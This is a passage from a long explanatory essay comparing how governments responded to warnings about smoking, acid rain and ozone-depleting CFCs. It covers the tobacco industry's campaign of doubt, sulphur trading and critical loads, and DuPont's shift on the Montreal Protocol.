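In 2008 geneticists found variants on chromosome 15 that are associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer, so Fisher was right that such genes exist. But each copy raises the risk of lung cancer by about 30 percent, which is much too little to explain the link between smoking and the disease.

In 1964 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General reviewed the whole literature. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives the main results. In 25 pooled case-control studies, smokers' odds of lung cancer were 5.43 times those of non-smokers. In the seven studies that followed people over time, smokers' death rate from the disease was 10.8 times as high. The committee dismissed two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among the company's workers, because they had no record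 of who smoked and compared the workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work. According to Alberg, Shopland and Cummings, the committee concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer in men and that the danger justified "remedial action".

The committee wrote that statistics alone could not prove causation, and that people had to judge it from several kinds of evidence. Hill explained how in a lecture of 1965. He listed nine things to look at:

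- the strength of the association
- its consistency across studies
- its specificity to one disease
- whether the exposure came first
- whether more exposure brought more disease
- biological plausibility
- coherence with what else is known
- experimental evidence
- analogy with known causes

Hill did not intend his viewpoints on causation as a checklist. He thought that none of them could settle the question and that none was indispensable. Smoking showed that specificity, for example, was not essential. In 1950 Doll and Hill had counted it in favour of their conclusion that they saw the association only with lung cancer. The doctors study later linked smoking to many other diseases, so the association was no longer specific, but the case for causation was stronger than before.

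Hill also thought that the evidence needed before acting depended on what people would have to give up. Slight evidence might be enough to withdraw a drug for morning sickness, but he wanted very strong evidence before anyone made people give up cigarettes they enjoyed. The judges in the *Ethyl* case also varied the standard, but according to how likely and how severe the harm was. Hill's approach favours delay when a hazard has become part of daily life. But he added that all scientific work is incomplete, and that this does not entitle anyone to postpone action that seems necessary given what is already known.

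### The campaign of doubt

In late 1953, newspapers reported that tar from cigarette smoke produced tumours on the skin of mice. That December, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products did not harm health, called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration", and promised to pay for research through a new industry committee. A chemist at one of the companies, R. J. Reynolds, had reviewed the evidence a year earlier and concluded that it tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

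Smokers who wanted to carry on needed only a reason to believe that the question was still open, not proof that cigarettes were safe. Tobacco companies could always supply that reason by calling for more research. A 1969 memo at one of them, Brown & Williamson, described the strategy as "Doubt is our product". The companies funded respectable scientists, often for work on heredity or the general biology of cancer, which did little to test whether cigarettes caused it.

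Kehoe's rule on leaded gasoline had similarly let sales continue until somebody proved harm. The tobacco companies kept demanding proof after it had arrived, partly because admitting harm could have cost them heavily in lawsuits by dying smokers. In court they often argued that smokers had known the risks all along, while their spokesmen told the public that the risks were unproven.

The US Justice Department sued the tobacco companies in 1999. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had broken federal racketeering law by conspiring for about 50 years to deceive the public. They had denied that smoking caused disease, although their own scientists knew it did. They had also denied that nicotine was addictive while controlling the dose to keep people smoking, and had sold "light" cigarettes as less harmful, knowing they were not. She also found that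 they had marketed to teenagers and played down the danger of secondhand smoke. An appeals court had already ruled that the government could not recover past profits, so the main penalty was an order to publish corrections. After years of appeals, the first corrections appeared in newspapers in November 2017, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

### Addiction, tax revenue and the missing substitute

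Smokers believed doubts about the link to cancer partly because nicotine made them want to. Doll and Hill noticed that people found it hard to stop smoking. When Britain raised the tobacco duty sharply in 1947, many smokers cut down a lot, but within months went back to some or all of their old consumption. In the United States, the Surgeon General's 1964 committee classed smoking as a habit, and no Surgeon General's report called nicotine addictive until 1988. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive.

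Governments also had a financial interest in cigarettes. In the early 1950s, tobacco supplied well over a tenth of the British government's revenue. The health minister, Iain Macleod, chain-smoked through the 1954 press conference at which he said the link with lung cancer seemed real.

Nobody had a substitute that smokers would accept. Drivers could switch to unleaded gasoline and their cars ran as before, but smokers wanted nicotine, and for decades cigarettes were by far the most effective way to deliver it. Nicotine patches reached the American market only in the early 1990s. Tobacco companies offered filters and low-tar brands, so worried smokers who might have quit could switch instead. People drew harder on these cigarettes to get their usual dose, and Doll and colleagues note that the hazards remained substantial.

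### What brought smoking down

West, a British specialist in smoking cessation, sums up the century's response to smoking as "too little, too late" and writes that no government took serious action until the 1970s. He suspects that the most effective protection so far came from companies being unable to reach some markets or profit there, and from taboos that kept women in many countries from smoking, rather than from health policy.

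The American dates in The Spokesman-Review's *The Decline Of Smoking* support him. Warnings went on packs in 1966, and the federal government banned broadcast advertising in 1971. The first state law requiring separate smoking areas in public places, Minnesota's, took effect in 1975. Congress doubled the federal cigarette tax to 16 cents a pack only in 1982. The tax had not changed since 1951, and inflation had reduced its real value. The labels don't count as a binding rule that cut exposure, so with 1950 as the warning date, the American response lag is 21 years if the advertising ban counts and 25 if it doesn't and the Minnesota law is used instead.

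Raising prices is the best-documented way to reduce smoking. In rich countries, a 10 percent increase cuts consumption by roughly 4 percent, and teenagers respond more than adults. Smoke-free laws became easier to pass after studies, beginning in 1981, linked lung cancer in non-smokers to a husband's or wife's smoking. Until then the industry could say that smokers harmed only themselves. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in 2004, and many countries followed.

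Lawsuits against the tobacco companies succeeded when states began to sue. Individual smokers had sued since 1954 and won almost nothing, because jurors tended to blame the smoker. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers. Jurors could not blame a state for smoking, and the state had to show only what share of its bills came from smoking, which epidemiologists could estimate, rather than what had caused any one patient's cancer. In November 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years, stopped advertising with billboards and cartoon characters, and closed the research body that had grown out of the Frank Statement.

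The tobacco companies also raised prices by 45 cents a pack. In the CDC figures, cigarette consumption per head fell 7.6 percent in 1999, the largest annual drop between 1985 and 2004. The price rise probably explains much of that, though smoking was already declining. The companies' payments to the states shrink if sales fall, so the settlement gave the states a reason to hope that people would keep smoking.

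The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which countries adopted in 2003, commits its members to taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free public places. More than 180 countries have joined, but the United States signed it and never ratified it. Reubi reports that experts and historians say the four-stage model and new estimates of deaths played a decisive part in the convention's adoption. Governments in stage I or II could use the model to see how many deaths to expect from smoking that was just beginning.

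By 2004, 54 years after the warning, American cigarette consumption per head had fallen 58 percent from its 1963 peak, well short of the 90 percent fall that would end the phase-out lag. Even so, Sheridan (2014) reports an estimate that the change in American smoking habits prevented eight million early deaths in the 50 years after the Surgeon General's report.

According to WHO (2025), 1.2 billion people, or about one adult in five, used tobacco in 2024, down from 1.38 billion in 2000. The number of users has fallen by 120 million since 2010, which WHO describes as a 27 percent drop. That percentage presumably refers to the share of adults who use tobacco, because the number of users fell by only about 9 percent. UN News (2025) reports that South-East Asia accounts for over half of the global decline, and that tobacco use among men there fell from 70 percent to 37 percent. WHO attributes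 more than 7 million deaths a year to tobacco, including those of about 1.6 million non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke.

### Bans by year of birth

Britain has now gone further than taxes and smoke-free laws with the Tobacco and Vapes Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. From 1 January 2027, shops may never sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 (Hart, 2026, *Tobacco And Vapes Act 2026 Becomes Law*). Existing smokers can still buy it, so the law forces nobody to quit and avoids the hardest part of the addiction problem. The Maldives brought in a similar ban in November 2025, and *Behind the push to make smoking and vaping illegal for a generation* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes a campaign for one in Canada.

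New Zealand passed such a law first, in December 2022. A new government repealed it in early 2024, before the sales ban took effect. Its finance minister had said that revenue from continued sales would help pay for tax cuts.

In *A new generation of the same old nicotine policy mistakes*, Bentley (2026) objects that these laws undermine adults' freedom and ignore the failures of earlier prohibitions. Smokers can now use e-cigarettes as a substitute, though health officials disagree about them. About half of the people who vape in Britain are former smokers and around 40 percent still smoke, according to the charity Action on Smoking and Health, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Child born in or after 2009?* (2026). Etienne Krug, a WHO director, says e-cigarettes are getting children addicted to nicotine earlier.

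The long delay between smoking and disease also slows the benefits of the new law. Most of the illness it prevents among people who would have started smoking in 2027 would have come after 2060. A University of Nottingham study, cited in Global News' *The U.K. just banned smoking for life for youth* (2026), projects that the ban will add about 88,000 years of healthy life by 2075. Smoking now kills about 64,000 people a year in England alone.

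## How did Europe and North America come to cut acid rain?

Unlike smoking, acid rain does much of its damage hundreds of kilometres from the chimneys that cause it, often in another country, so the governments that could stop it had little reason of their own to try. Scandinavian scientists warned about it in the late 1960s. A group of European countries and Canada agreed on a first binding cut in emissions in 1985, and the United States passed its own law to reduce them in 1990.

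### How acid rain forms

Coal and oil contain sulphur, which becomes sulphur dioxide when they burn. Very hot flames also produce nitrogen oxides. In the atmosphere these gases turn into sulphuric and nitric acid, which reach the ground in rain, snow and dry particles. The gases last only days in the air, but wind can carry them far in that time.

Acid rain does its slow damage in the soil. Soils hold calcium and magnesium, which neutralise acid, and weathering rock replaces what the acid uses up. If acid arrives faster than the rock weathers, this reserve shrinks, though a lake fed by that soil can look normal for years. Once the reserve runs low, the acid frees aluminium, which can poison tree roots and kills fish when it washes into lakes. Limestone country can absorb acid more or less indefinitely, but the thin soils over granite in much of Scandinavia have only a small reserve. The stock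 that accumulates is therefore the damage to the soil, which can last for decades after the air is clean.

Earlier clean-air rules made the problem worse. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that electricity companies built more than 400 tall chimneys, many of them over 500 feet high, to meet the American air quality standards of the 1970s. The air near the power plants improved, but the sulphur came down as acid tens or hundreds of miles downwind.

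### Odén and the exporting countries

The Scottish chemist Robert Angus Smith described acid rain around Manchester in 1852 and later named it. Norwegian salmon catches fell in the early 1900s, and in 1927 Knut Dahl suggested that acid water might be killing the fish. Between 1955 and 1963 Eville Gorham worked out much of the modern explanation in England and Canada, but his work met what he called a "thundering silence". This history comes from *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019). It fits poorly with Olson and Rejeski's view that acid rain emerged fairly rapidly, because pollution had gone on for more than a century before people suddenly noticed the problem.

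The Swedish scientist Svante Odén made them notice. In October 1967 he published a newspaper article titled "An Insidious Chemical Warfare Among the Nations of Europe". Unlike Smith, he had long records to draw on. Swedish researchers had measured the chemistry of rain since 1947, originally to find out how much it fertilised crops, and their network had spread across Europe. The records showed rain becoming more acid, and Odén linked this to rising sulphur emissions. According to *A chronology of global air quality*, the main emitters he had in mind were Britain, Germany, France and Poland, and the main losses were fish in Scandinavia.

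Sweden took the matter to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most members of its air pollution committee thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. The Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, changed their minds by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents. Eleven countries then measured how sulphur moved over Western Europe and drew up "blame matrices", tables estimating how much of each country's sulphur fell on each of the others. In 1977 they reported that emissions from other European countries measurably affected the air in every country.

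Knowing which countries were responsible did not give them a reason to pay for cuts. If three quarters of a country's sulphur falls abroad, its citizens pay the whole cost of each cut and get a quarter of the benefit. Britain was in roughly this position, since the prevailing winds carried much of its sulphur out over the North Sea. Glantz called officials who escape the harm they approve "risk makers", and the term fits whole countries here. The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which countries on both sides of the Cold War signed in 1979, set up shared monitoring but did not limit emissions.

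### West Germany changes sides

In 1980 the German soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was threatening Europe's forests. His long-term experiments in the Solling hills showed that pollution had changed the soil and was releasing aluminium. Newspapers filled with photographs of dying trees, many from the "Black Triangle", where Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia met and power stations burned high-sulphur brown coal. West Germany had resisted binding limits, but now it saw itself as a victim, and in 1983 its government ordered large power stations to remove most of the sulphur from their exhaust.

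Meanwhile, countries that wanted to act had formed a "club" within the convention to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent. Their goal became the 1985 protocol, which required members to make the cut between 1980 and 1993. Britain did not join. Most of the countries that did reported meeting the target, though not always because of the treaty. Grennfelt and colleagues write that emissions in Eastern Europe hardly fell in the 1980s, even in countries that had signed, and dropped substantially only when communist governments and much of their industry collapsed around 1990.

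### Critical loads

The 30 percent figure was a round number that enough governments could accept, and it wasn't derived from what lakes or forests needed. It treated a tonne of sulphur falling on limestone the same as a tonne falling on granite. The critical load replaced it. *High-resolution maps of critical loads for sulfur and nitrogen in China* defines this as the most acid deposition that would not damage soil and surface water in the long term. It is roughly the amount that a place can neutralise every year without depleting its capacity to do so.

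Suppose a granite area can neutralise 3 kilograms of sulphur per hectare a year, a limestone area can neutralise 30, and both receive 15. A 30 percent cut everywhere lowers deposition to 10.5 kilograms. The limestone area was already safe without the cut, and the granite area still receives more than three times what it can neutralise. Protecting the granite area requires an 80 percent cut in the sulphur that reaches it, and the blame matrix shows which countries that sulphur comes from.

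To set the limits, scientists used chemical measures as proxies for biological harm. For lakes they generally used the water's remaining capacity to neutralise acid, and for forests the ratio of aluminium to calcium in soil water. In 1988 the convention's members agreed to map their critical loads, and a computer model then calculated the cheapest set of national cuts that would bring deposition closer to them. The second sulphur protocol, signed in 1994, gave each country its own ceiling on this basis, and Britain signed it after staying out of the first.

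Industry groups criticised the models, which did rest on many simplifications. Scientists had also been sceptical of critical loads at first. Grennfelt and colleagues think governments accepted the results partly because any country could check the data and calculations for itself. But a critical load is only the level of pollution below which further damage should stop, and it can't be used to work out when a lake will recover.

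### The American law of 1990

The United States began a national network to monitor acid rain in 1976 but passed no law to control it for another 14 years. Power stations in the Midwest burned high-sulphur coal from nearby mines, and much of the acid fell on the Northeast and eastern Canada. Members of Congress tended to vote on such questions by region rather than by party. George H. W. Bush had promised in his campaign to act, and as president he proposed a trading system for sulphur emissions. In 1990 the Senate passed the Clean Air Act Amendments by 89 votes to 11 and the House by 401 to 21, with large majorities of both parties in favour.

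The law aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level. From 1995 it covered the 263 dirtiest coal-burning units. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 units under a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half of what power plants had emitted in 1980. The government gave the plants allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. Plants could sell spare allowances or save them for later years, and any plant that emitted more than its allowances covered had to buy more or pay a fine of $2,000 a ton. Instruments in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and nearly every plant complied.

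Trading saves money because some plants can cut sulphur more cheaply than others. Suppose two plants emit 30,000 tons each and the government gives each of them 20,000 allowances. One can cut for $100 a ton and the other for $500. If each cuts 10,000 tons, the total cost is $6 million. If the first cuts 20,000 tons and sells its 10,000 spare allowances to the second, the total cost is $2 million and emissions are the same 40,000 tons. At $300 an allowance, both companies are better off than if each had cut 10,000 tons. The EPA had used a similar idea when it let refiners trade lead credits.

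Some people objected to selling "rights to pollute", and others feared that plants buying allowances would leave pockets of very dirty air nearby. Those pockets did not appear to any significant extent. In theory, trading leads to the same pattern of cuts no matter who gets the allowances first, so Congress could give them out for free in ways that won votes without weakening the cap.

### Forecast and actual costs

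Around 1990 some economists expected the programme's benefits to be about equal to its costs. Schmalensee and Stavins put the actual cost at $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year, in 2000 dollars, and report that this was substantially below the forecasts. They also estimate that trading cost 15 to 90 percent less than rules telling each plant what to do would have. The range is wide because the saving depends on which rules trading is compared with.

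Trading was only one reason costs were low. A federal commission set railway freight rates until Congress freed them in two laws, in 1976 and 1980, for reasons unrelated to pollution. Between 1979 and 1993, the average cost of moving coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana to Midwestern power plants fell by more than half. This coal is cheap to mine and low in sulphur, and engineers found inexpensive ways to burn it in boilers designed for eastern coal. Emissions from the plants the acid rain law would cover fell between 1985 and 1993, before it took effect.

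In the programme's early years, about a third of the emission cuts came from cheaper rail transport and two thirds from the programme. Of the first 263 units, 52 percent mainly switched to low-sulphur coal or blended it in, and they made 59 percent of the cuts. About 10 percent installed scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of the exhaust, and made 28 percent of the cuts. Cheap low-sulphur coal would have lowered the cost of other regulation too, but companies could not have used it to comply with a rule that forced every plant to install a scrubber. Unlike the tobacco companies, the power companies thus had a substitute that their customers would never notice.

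The benefits also differed from what anyone had predicted. Schmalensee and Stavins put them at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, nearly all from people living longer and healthier lives because they breathe fewer fine sulphate particles. Most of the evidence that these particles kill people came in the decade after Congress voted. The law was meant to protect lakes and other ecosystems, but Schmalensee and Stavins value that benefit at about $0.5 billion a year. One study they cite, however, puts it above the programme's cost.

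### Emissions have fallen much faster than lakes have recovered

American power plants emitted 15.9 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990, 10.2 million in 2004 and 5.1 million in 2010. By 2021 emissions under the Acid Rain Program were 936,000 tons, 94 percent below 1990, according to EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023). *A probe into the acid deposition mitigation path in China* reports that sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by more than 90 percent since 1980 in both Europe and the United States, and nitrogen oxide emissions by more than 60 percent. Ammonia emissions, which come mostly from farms and add to nitrogen pollution, had fallen by only 20 to 30 percent in Europe by 2019.

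If Odén's article counts as the warning, the response lag is 16 years for West Germany, 18 for the first European protocol and 23 for the United States. Counting from Gorham's first work adds 12 years to each. American power plants reached a 90 percent cut in emissions between 2010 and 2021, so their phase-out lag, counted from Odén's article, is between 43 and 54 years.

Lakes and soils have recovered much more slowly than the air. The EPA reports that freshwater ecosystems in the eastern United States have improved, but Schmalensee and Stavins note that reversing acidification has taken much longer than expected. The soil has to rebuild its calcium from slowly weathering rock. At Risdalsheia, Norwegian researchers covered a whole catchment to see how it would respond if emissions fell. Grennfelt and colleagues expect the effects of past emissions to last for decades.

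### The forests that did not die

Europe's forests did not die on the scale that newspapers predicted in the early 1980s. Trees died in badly polluted places such as the Black Triangle, and surveys elsewhere found thinning crowns, but researchers had trouble showing that acid rain was the only cause, or even the main one. A large Norwegian research programme that ran from 1972 to 1980 had already found strong evidence that acid rain was killing fish, but no significant evidence that it was harming Norway's forests.

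Government emission cuts probably explain only a small part of the forests' survival, because Eastern Europe's emissions stayed high throughout the 1980s, when the predicted collapse should have been under way. The cuts may have helped, especially where soils were close to their limits.

I don't think the outcome settles whether West Germany was wrong to act, because the decision had other support. The evidence on lakes and fish was already good, scrubbers existed, and being wrong would have meant somewhat higher electricity bills. Hill's view that the evidence needed depends on what people must give up would have favoured acting here. The health benefits were large, but they weren't foreseen. West Germany, a major exporter of the pollution, was moved to act by the weakest of the claims about acid rain, after years of better evidence about fish in other countries had failed to persuade it.

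### American rules in 2025 and 2026

The allowance market had collapsed long before then. The 1990 law did not let the EPA lower the cap when the evidence on fine particles came in. The agency tried to tighten the cap through a separate rule in 2005, and allowance prices rose above $1,200 a ton. In July 2008 a federal court struck down the rule because it allowed unlimited trading between states without regard to which state's pollution harmed which, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The replacement rule of 2011 sharply limited trading between states. An allowance cost 35 cents in the EPA's *2014 SO2 Allowance Auction*.

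Sulphur dioxide emissions from US coal-fired plants rose again in 2025, to about 705,000 tons, up 18 percent from 597,000 in 2024, as Reilly (2026) reports in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*. Electricity generation from coal grew by 13 percent. The Trump administration has made some plants stay open past their retirement dates, and experts also point to growing demand for electricity, including from new computing centres. An EPA spokeswoman accused critics of cherry-picking a single year. Emissions are still less than 5 percent of what power plants released in 1990, but the increase is among the largest in percentage terms for at least 25 years.

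The administration is also loosening related rules. In February 2026 the EPA (2026) repealed the 2024 amendments that had tightened limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants. The amendments did not limit sulphur dioxide directly, but an analyst at the Natural Resources Defense Council found that sulphur emissions grew disproportionately at 71 plants exempted from them. The EPA denies any real connection. The Good Neighbor Plan of 2023 would have limited nitrogen oxides that drift across state lines and form ozone. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2024 after upwind states and companies objected, and in January 2026 the EPA proposed to accept eight upwind states' own plans instead, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Air Transport Rules*.

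The Acid Rain Program still exists, and the EPA scheduled its 34th annual allowance auction for 31 March 2026. The cap is still 8.95 million tons, more than 12 times what coal plants emitted in 2025, so emissions could rise a long way before reaching it.

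## Why did governments phase out ozone-depleting chemicals so quickly?

In 1974 two chemists predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would thin the ozone layer. Four years later the United States banned them from most spray cans. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve production, and by 1992 they had strengthened it into a ban. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) reports that world production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade. Cutting leaded gasoline by a similar amount took about six decades from the first warning.

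Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors, which had introduced leaded gasoline, developed CFCs in the late 1920s as a refrigerant that was neither poisonous nor flammable, unlike those then in use. DuPont sold CFCs under the name Freon, and they also became a standard cleaner for electronic parts.

### How chlorine destroys ozone without being used up

CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock, who had invented an instrument that could detect traces of them, found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California at Irvine, worked out where the gases would end up. They drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through two reactions:

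Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, a free oxygen atom removes that oxygen atom from the chlorine, which can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can repeat this many thousands of times before it ends up in a stable compound that sinks and washes out in rain, so small amounts of CFCs can do a lot of damage.

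The consequences of ozone loss were easy to explain. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light through, and people already knew that too much sun causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland's critics could question how much ozone would disappear, but they could not easily argue that losing it would be harmless, the way Kehoe had argued that low levels of lead were. The risk also fell on everyone, including voters in the countries that made the chemicals.

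### The American ban on spray cans

DuPont and other chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into academic research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). DuPont warned that industries relying on CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Tobacco companies had made similar promises in 1954 and broken them, but DuPont did stop making CFCs, more than a decade after its promise.

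Consumers acted before Congress did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would remove CFCs from its sprays. Other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and New York required labels. In August 1977 Congress passed a national ban, to take effect in 1978. Nobody had yet observed ozone loss, but pump sprays cost about the same as aerosols, so Americans gave up very little. By Hill's reasoning about cigarettes, fairly modest evidence was therefore enough.

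The ban left American manufacturers with more factory capacity than they needed, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for over a decade. European governments rejected the American approach, so companies such as Britain's ICI kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. After that, DuPont had good reason to fear another rule that applied only in the United States.

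In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend controls to other uses and eventually to ban CFCs altogether. DuPont helped organise a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the proposal. Little resistance was needed, because the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss from more than 10 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, the Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and the public thought the problem was over. DuPont stopped funding its research on replacements.

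If the 1978 ban counts as the first binding rule, the response lag is only four years. But by the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the decline in their use in American spray cans. The amount of CFCs in the atmosphere had grown throughout.

### The hole over Antarctica

In 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. NASA's satellites showed that the thinning covered an area the size of a continent. Some ozone remains there even so. According to dpa-AFX's *2026 Ozone Hole Seventh Largest By Area* (2026), scientists define the hole as the area with less than 220 Dobson units of ozone, where 100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground level.

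Scientists had expected ozone to decline gradually over many decades. Their models left out the clouds that form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic stratosphere. During the winter, reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine from stable compounds into forms that sunlight can break apart. When the sun returns in spring, a large amount of chlorine starts destroying ozone at once, so the damage there was sudden even though the chlorine had built up slowly.

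Politicians and campaigners acted while researchers still disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural cause was responsible for the hole. In 1986 the head of the EPA said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the image of a hole attracted attention that a declining trend never could have, and call it a political trigger "even if it was not a scientific one". West Germany had also acted on a frightening claim about its forests before scientists had settled the cause. In the ozone case, the claim proved correct. Aircraft flying over Antarctica in 1987 detected chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. The results came out just after governments had signed the treaty.

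### Why DuPont changed its position

Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated the CFC industry. DuPont, the largest producer, had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, so it could afford to lose them.

In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFCs. Its executives later said they had simply followed the science, which is partly true. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran ozone models that assumed production would rise as the company's own data suggested. Nearly every scenario showed significant ozone loss, and they recommended holding production at its current level. But the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still in dispute, and even after the Montreal Protocol was signed, DuPont maintained that the evidence justified limiting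 production but not cutting it immediately.

The threat of regulation was also growing. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the head of the Alliance thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont preferred a weaker international treaty to another national ban, but would support a treaty only if assured that its terms would not favor European companies.

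Maxwell and Briscoe emphasize producers' profits most. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with thin margins. The replacements would sell for five to ten times as much, and small competitors could not match the chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment they required. But nobody would buy the replacements while CFCs were available, which is why DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, later wrote that they "could never hope to compete." A global limit on CFCs would create a market for them. Buyers had little reason to resist, because CFCs made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

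I don't think profit alone explains the timing. DuPont's margins had been poor since the 1970s, and it had identified several possible replacements by the end of that decade, yet it fought the EPA's proposal in 1980 and then dropped the research. The main change by 1986 was political, after the discovery of the ozone hole. Profit better explains why DuPont responded to the threat of regulation by supporting a treaty, when the tobacco companies had spent decades fighting regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that politics, science and economic incentives were all necessary, though a single case can't really establish that. They also relied on interviews with DuPont officials, who had reason to present the company as responsible. The evidence about profit is more credible because it doesn't flatter the company.

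In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe suggest this was because DuPont had already decided in 1986 that its future business would be in replacements for CFCs.

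The plan worked less well than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped cleaning them, rather than wait for a new chemical. DuPont lost its most profitable remaining CFC market as a result. Congress taxed the extra profits that scarcity brought to CFC producers. In 1990 it also limited some of the replacements, called HCFCs, because they still damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did.

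### Did the treaty create the substitutes?

If substitutes already existed in 1987, the treaty may have done little more than confirm what companies were about to do anyway. Sunstein claimed that American manufacturers had already begun to switch. Dugoua tested this by counting how often scientific articles and American patents mentioned 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs.

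A rise in those counts after 1987 would not by itself show that the treaty had an effect, because chemists might have been publishing more about everything. She therefore compared the 14 molecules with hazardous air pollutants that industry used in similar ways but that had no connection with ozone. Suppose patents mentioning a substitute rose from 10 a year to 50, while those mentioning a comparable pollutant rose from 10 to 15. She would attribute 35 of the 40 extra patents to the treaty and the other five to the general trend. Dugoua used software that sorts documents by topic to match the molecules with pollutants that had a similar scientific and industrial context.

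Before 1987 there were few patents or articles on the substitutes, and the numbers were flat. Dugoua estimates that the treaty then raised patents by 400 percent and articles by 500 percent. The increase became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles, a delay about as long as it takes to turn new research into publications. When she instead compared the substitutes with a mix of control molecules weighted to match their earlier history, the increases were about 135 and 180 percent, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Congress also tightened the rules on hazardous air pollutants in 1990. If that discouraged work on the control molecules, the estimates would overstate the treaty's effect.

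Dugoua finds that patents on substitutes increased gradually over several years after the treaty was signed in September 1987, which fits new research better than the release of existing work. If companies had already developed substitutes in secret and waited for the treaty to create a market, she would expect a burst of patents right after the signing. Waiting would also have been risky, because competitors were working on related chemicals and could have patented a substitute first. Consumer pressure doesn't explain the increase either, since patents rose about as much for molecules that no consumer product contained.

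Dugoua agrees that chemists had known about the molecules for decades, but they did not know how toxic the molecules were, how they behaved in a compressor, or how to adapt existing equipment. This is consistent with Maxwell and Briscoe's account, in which DuPont's candidates of the late 1970s were too toxic or too expensive and the company shelved them. The treaty seems to have followed the discovery of the substitutes and prompted much of the work that made them usable.

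### What the treaty was worth to the United States

CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, unlike the sulphur in acid rain, so every country that releases them harms itself as well as others. In 1987 the US president's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that preventing future skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, using either the EPA's or the industry's cost estimate.

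The EPA's figures, in billions of 1985 dollars, show how large the difference was:

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US |
|---|---|---|
| All members carry out the treaty | 3,575 | 21 |
| The US makes the same cuts alone | 1,363 | 21 |

For the United States, the benefits were therefore about 170 times the costs with the treaty, and about 65 times if it had acted alone. Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that this domestic calculation drove American support for the treaty, and that the country rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change because the same kind of calculation gave the opposite result.

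The total depends on projections far into the future and on a fairly low discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of later benefits. A higher rate would make the benefits much smaller. But the conclusion would have been the same even if the EPA had overstated them many times over.

Sunstein's argument explains why the United States wanted a treaty, but it explains the timing less well. He also writes that many countries gained from acting alone, yet European governments had rejected controls on spray cans for years, and European producers accepted a cap in 1987 only if it left room for some growth.

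### How the treaty works

The Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998. Dugoua describes this as about what the industry thought it could manage with enough research. Some cuts were easy, since companies could recycle CFCs or waste less, but refrigerators and air conditioners needed new molecules. As research made those molecules cheaper, governments could agree to more. They adopted a complete phase-out in London in 1990 and added more chemicals and controls in Copenhagen in 1992.

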